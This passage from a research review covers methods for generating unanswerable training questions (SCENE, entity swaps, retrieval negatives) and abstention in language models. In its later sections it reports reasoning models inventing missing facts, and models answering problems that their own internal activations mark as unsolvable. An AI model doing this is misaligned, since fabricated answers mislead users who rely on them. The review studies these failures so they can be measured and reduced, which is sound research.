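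Much of the gain on ACE-whQA seems to come from greater readiness to abstain. SCENE with Retrieval scores 25.1 points lower on answerable questions than the positive-only model. The confidence threshold gives a rough estimate of how much abstention alone can add, since it lets the model abstain without changing what it has learned. On ACE-whQA, the threshold yields 23.7 of the 27.5 points that SCENE with Retrieval gains over the positive-only model, or 86%. On SQuAD 2.0, the corresponding share is 34%. These shares are somewhat inflated because Fu and colleagues tuned the threshold on labelled target data. Still, a model trained only on positives seems to be noticeably less confident when a simple sentence lacks the answer, and it mostly needs a way to abstain.

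Weighting answerable and unanswerable questions equally favours a model that abstains a lot. If only one question in five were unanswerable, the average based on the ACE-whQA scores would be about 72 for the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 66 for SCENE with Retrieval. SCENE scores higher once roughly 30% of questions have no answer. Wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions count the same in these scores, so SCENE would look better where a wrong answer does more harm, as it might in a medical setting.

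Reporting how often a model abstains on answerable and on unanswerable questions separates knowledge from caution more clearly. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this for language models trained to reply "I don't know". Its score is (100 − the percentage of such replies on answerable questions + the percentage on unanswerable questions) / 2, so a model that always gives this reply gets 50. Among the training methods the paper compares, R-Tuning produces very high rates of "I don't know" even on answerable questions. Fu and colleagues' tables give the abstention rate for unanswerable questions but not for answerable ones, where an F1 of 61.7 combines the effects of abstentions and of wrong or incomplete spans.

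### Removing parts of the method

SCENE has a filter and a labelling rule, and both add complexity. To see whether they matter, Fu and colleagues removed them in turn and kept Retrieval in each version below:

| Version | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | SQuAD 2.0, all | ACE-whQA, answerable | ACE-whQA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every rewrite NoAns | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 27.5 | 62.6 |
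| Keep only rewrites labelled NoAns | 82.5 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| Self-label without the filter | 74.9 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 41.6 | 68.1 |
| Full method | 81.4 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 73.1 |

The crudest version of SCENE skips the filter and the self-labelling and labels every rewrite unanswerable, including those that still have an answer. On SQuAD 2.0, it scores only 1.3 points below the full method. Since Retrieval alone scores 64.2, most of SCENE's benefit on this test comes from having rewritten questions, and careful labels add a little more.

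Labels matter much more on ACE-whQA. The version that labels every rewrite unanswerable scores 27.5 on answerable questions there because it abstains far too often, and its average is below that of Shuffle alone. Removing the filter lowers the score by 5.0 points on ACE-whQA and 1.9 on SQuAD 2.0. The filter and the self-labelling therefore seem useful mainly for limiting abstention when the questions are unfamiliar.

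Keeping only the rewrites labelled NoAns makes the model abstain less on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, at 59.0% compared with 62.2% for the full method. This is surprising, because removing the rewrites that keep an answer should make it abstain more. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to detect rewriting. If every question that BART has edited is a negative, the model can get the label from slightly odd wording and ignore the passage, which doesn't help on unanswerable questions written by people. Including rewrites that keep an answer breaks the link between odd wording and NoAns.

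Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they labelled every rewrite NoAns and also dropped Retrieval, the score on unanswerable questions fell from 70.8 to 58.8. Retrieval's negatives use the original, human-written questions, so they also keep a model from relying on wording alone. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) makes a similar guess about a different technique. Swapping words for antonyms produced less useful training questions than swapping names, and some of the antonym questions were incoherent, which may have made them easy to spot.

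The results on ACE-whQA fit this explanation less well, because keeping only NoAns rewrites makes the model abstain more on both kinds of unanswerable question. Sulem and colleagues generated many of their questions from a template, including oddly worded ones such as "Where is the loss?". A model that has learned to associate odd wording with unanswerable questions might abstain on these because of the wording alone. Fu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. One test would be to train a classifier to identify BART's rewrites without seeing the passage, much as Gururangan and colleagues tested entailment data without the premises.

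The choice of easy negatives matters too. Adding Shuffle to Retrieval and SCENE leaves the SQuAD 2.0 score practically unchanged, at 71.7 F1, but lowers the ACE-whQA score from 73.1 to 65.9. Fu and colleagues call Shuffle redundant when Retrieval is present, which would explain the unchanged score but not the drop. Someone with no real negatives to test on could not predict this drop, and the headline figures are for the combination that did best on each task.

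### How far the results reach

All of these experiments use RoBERTa-base, so they don't show whether SCENE would help a larger or differently designed model. Fu and colleagues left out large language models partly because, in 2023, smaller models trained for a specific task still performed better. They also worried that large models' training data already included SQuAD, and that training on human feedback had made these models decline some questions. Either would make it hard to tell what SCENE had added.

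The experiments cover three tasks, each with one new class whose meaning Fu and colleagues fixed in advance, so they do not show whether the method would work for other tasks or for several new classes at once. The extractive question answering scores are averages of three runs. This is enough to establish the large differences on SQuAD 2.0, where scores hardly vary between runs, but the averages are less informative on ACE-whQA, where SCENE with Retrieval has a standard deviation of 4.2 points on answerable questions.

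No independent replication of SCENE appears to have been published. Tran and Kretchmar cite the method but did not rerun it, so their results can be used to check only the SQuAD 2.0 model that Fu and colleagues compared with SCENE.

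## Other ways to get negative examples and how to choose

Most alternatives to SCENE start from a dataset that already has real negatives and add more. Some need much less compute, but their scores can't be compared with SCENE's because SCENE starts with no negatives.

### Trained generators and word swaps

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained a neural network to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. For training data, they paired an answerable question in SQuAD 2.0 with an unanswerable one when the same span was the right answer to the first and the plausible wrong answer to the second, since two such questions are probably alike. For instance, "Victoria Department of Education" links a question about who runs the public schools in Victoria with one about who runs the waste management. This gave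 17,475 training pairs, all of which depend on human-written negatives, which SCENE does not use.

SCENE hides the passage from BART, and a test by Zhu and colleagues supports that choice. When they hid the passage from their own generator, its questions became only slightly less similar to the human-written ones (the score on GLEU-4, a measure of overlapping phrases, fell from 29.4 to 27.5). Hiding the original question cut the score to 6.2.

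Adding the generated questions to the SQuAD 2.0 training data raised BERT-large's F1 score from 81.3 to 83.0. In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow found no gain from the same questions. They proposed antonym and entity swaps, which need no training and resemble the rule-based edits of 2018. But their entity swaps take the new name, date or number from the passage, so a question about how old Beyoncé was when she met LaTavia Roberson becomes one about Kelly Rowland.

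They trained BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 with each kind of extra question, and three annotators judged a sample of 100 questions per method. The annotators saw the two kinds of swap as one group:

| Added to SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | Judged unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | |
| Zhu and colleagues' generator | 81.0 | 56% |
| CRQDA, a larger generator from 2020 | 82.0 | 91% |
| Antonym swaps | 82.4 | 78% |
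| Entity swaps | 83.6 | 78% |

CRQDA's questions are nearly always unanswerable, but many are gibberish. The crowdworkers' own questions scored 83% on the same check, so the swaps are almost as reliable. Errors in the swaps come from facts elsewhere in the passage or from the logic of the question. For example, "Chopin's father married who?" becomes "Chopin's mother married who?", which the passage still answers.

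Training with entity swaps scored 1.6 points higher than training with CRQDA and 2.4 points higher than training with no extra data. But every model in the table also trained on SQuAD 2.0's human-written negatives, so 83.6 isn't comparable with SCENE's 71.8. The closest comparison is RoBERTa-base trained on SQuAD 2.0 with extra questions, where entity swaps raised the score from 81.8 to 82.6 and SCENE raised it from 83.2 to 83.4. The swaps produced the larger gain, but their final score was still below SCENE's baseline, so differences in training settings could explain the result. A fair comparison would need a model trained on swaps without human-written negatives, which Gautam and colleagues didn't test.

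Extra negatives seem to help most when the model is weak or data is scarce. Entity swaps did not help RoBERTa-large, which scored 88.8 without them and 88.6 with them. On the English part of TydiQA, which has only about 8,600 training questions in this setup, adding 880 antonym swaps raised BERT-large's score from 54.4 to 63.7.

Entity swaps probably have an advantage over SCENE's rewrites because the swapped name always occurs in the passage. BART often inserts a name that doesn't, and a model can reject such a question just by looking for the name. This shortcut fails on entity swaps. SCENE's filter and self-labelling might catch some of the swaps that remain answerable, but neither paper tries the combination.

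### Matching the negatives to the use

Many systems answer questions from passages retrieved by a search engine, and some of those passages are on topic but lack the answer. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested whether random pairing prepares a model for such passages. They trained T5-XL, a model that writes its answers as text, on real Google queries with random passages as negatives. To test it, they had ChatGPT write short passages that discuss a question without answering it. One praises the actor who played King Joffrey in Game of Thrones but never names him.

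The model abstained on 98.0% of random passages but only 1.1% of related ones. When Abdumalikov and colleagues added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training data, abstention on the related passages rose to 99.9%. This agrees with Shuffle's failure on SQuAD 2.0. However, they didn't run a control with ChatGPT passages that contain the answer, so the model may partly have learned to abstain on vague text.

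SCENE also tests passages that mention the right answer in an unrelated context, such as one about the actor Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin. On these passages, the model trained on random pairs abstained only 68.1% of the time. It seems to have favoured answers it had already learned, a problem that could be worse in large models because they have memorised more facts.

However, SQuAD 2.0's negatives have limits. Three models that Tran and Kretchmar trained on them averaged 76.1 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions but 47.3 on questions matched with retrieved passages. For RoBERTa, the gap widened as training went on. Abdumalikov and colleagues' model may have avoided this because its training data also included random pairs.

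Tran and Kretchmar narrowed the gap by changing the training loss. The usual loss treats NoAns as a span at the marker that opens the input. Their loss trains the model to treat every word as equally unlikely to begin or end an answer, and the model abstains when even its best span has a negative score. They also gave some answerable questions a second, synthetic answer. Together these changes raised the 47.3 to 65.7, but lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions from 83.3 to 78.4. SCENE could probably use such a loss too, since most of its procedure concerns the data.

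### Abstention in large language models

It is no longer safe to assume that small models have the accuracy advantage Fu and colleagues cited in 2023, although they still do well at some narrow jobs. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark the wrong words in solutions to maths problems. On one standard test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.6 F1, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size, and 46.6 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored 86.7, but it had helped to produce the reference labels, which inflates its score. Cost and speed are now better reasons than accuracy for choosing a small model.

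More capable models are not automatically better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models abstained when they should, using 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A smaller language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical cases that lacked key details. Within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention.

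Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the versions they were built from, and found that the training made abstention worse by 24% on average. They created the maths negatives by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, sometimes after expressing doubt in their working. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models tested are from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

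The cause may be the same one that stops a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 from predicting NoAns. Reinforcement learning on maths usually rewards correct answers to solvable problems, so the model never gets a reward for abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a remedy that resembles SCENE. They used o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to make competition problems unsolvable. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". They replaced 10% of the training problems with such rewrites and rewarded the reply "I don't know" on them.

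The table gives results after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training with the 10% mixture. The first two columns of results show how often the model replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the last shows its accuracy on solvable problems from a 2023 competition:

| Model | Synthetic maths | Factual questions | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
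| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

On the four other maths tests, accuracy fell by at most 5 points. The smallest model needed a mixture of 30% before it learned to abstain reliably. The test's factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, had no answerable counterparts, so some of the gain on them may come from a general reluctance to answer factual questions.

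Song and colleagues label every rewrite unanswerable, as the crudest version of SCENE does. This is less risky for them because o3-mini follows an instruction to remove the solution, whereas BART fills gaps at random. Two of them checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which shows that even experts find such problems hard to label.

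Large models may also detect that a question has no answer without saying so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave Song and colleagues' problems to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models replied "I don't know" to only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, even though the prompt explicitly offered that option. By the end of the reasoning, however, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

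Liu and colleagues then monitored this signal while the models worked and steered them towards abstaining when it was strong. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than 3 points. Kamath and colleagues had found almost no such signal in a small model's confidence. In large models, negative examples may do more to bring out an existing ability than to create one. The method still needs some negative examples, since Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems.

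### Letting a large model write and label its own rewrites

A large model could in principle replace BART, the paraphrase detector and the model that supplies the labels. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested something similar with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question to try to change the answer to a given target, and then answered the rewrite in a fresh conversation.

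In one case, a model had to change a word problem about a box of sweets so that the answer rose from 16 pounds to 25. It changed a starting weight of 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then gave 26 as its own answer. On such school maths problems, the models' new answers matched the target for at most 13% of rewrites. On entailment, which is closer to SCENE's tasks, the rate ranged from 23% to 91% across models.

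When the earlier conversation stayed visible, agreement on the maths problems rose, in one model from 0% to 86%. The rewrites had not improved, so the model was probably repeating the target from earlier in the conversation. A large model used in this way should therefore label each rewrite in a new conversation that doesn't include the intended answer. Discarding rewrites whose label differs from the intended one would remove many errors, though a model can make the same mistake in both writing and labelling. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured only whether the model agreed with itself, and they didn't train anything on the results.

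A later project by two of SCENE's creators, Deqing Fu and Robin Jia, avoids self-labelling. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a checker that marks each word of an image description as right or wrong. They say that the SCENE paper inspired their way of making training data. Llama-3.1-70B, given only the text, makes a small change to a correct description, such as a different colour or number of objects. A second prompt checks that the new description isn't a paraphrase and that the change is of the intended kind. The changed words are then labelled "wrong". The method keeps SCENE's rewriting and its check for a change of meaning, but the label comes from the edit itself.

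On test descriptions altered in the same way, the better of the two checkers gave the correct overall verdict for 88.2%. A checker trained on the same data with one label per description reached 86.7%, so the main benefit of the marks is that they show where the error is. Three annotators took an average of 33 seconds to correct a description with the marks and 111 seconds with only an overall verdict.

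Min and colleagues argue that invented errors cover too few of the mistakes models really make, so they had several large models mark the errors in real solutions by GPT-4o-mini. But real errors from one model can be narrow too. Their largest detector scored 64.6 F1 on GPT-4o-mini's solutions and 41.4 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

### Choosing a method

If real negatives for the task exist, it makes sense to train on them first and then try entity swaps. Gautam and colleagues' swapping code has fewer than 150 lines, and 5,000 swapped questions were enough to improve performance on unanswerable questions by a large margin, with only a small drop on answerable ones. SCENE is hard to justify here because it added little to SQuAD 2.0.

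When no real negatives are available, Retrieval is the natural starting point for a small extractive model because it only requires searching the training passages. SCENE is worth the extra computing time if users are likely to ask questions that are almost answerable, such as one with a single wrong detail. Entity swaps are worth trying alongside SCENE because they take so little computation, although their value without real negatives is unknown.

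If a system searches for its passages, the negatives should include passages that its own search engine returns but that don't contain the answer. A large model could screen out any that give the answer in other words. Adding some subtly changed questions would help keep the system from learning to notice only mismatches in topic.

With a large general model, the easiest thing to try is a system prompt that explains when to abstain. If the developer also trains the model by reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' results suggest making about 10% of the problems unanswerable, and more for a very small model. For entailment, a large model that labels each new pair separately would probably do better than SCENE's rule, but its labels would need checking against a human-labelled sample.

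Each of these choices needs a small human-labelled test set with both answerable and unanswerable questions from the intended use. With 200 of each, the abstention rate on either type has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.25/200)), which is precise enough to show whether a model has merely learned to abstain more often.
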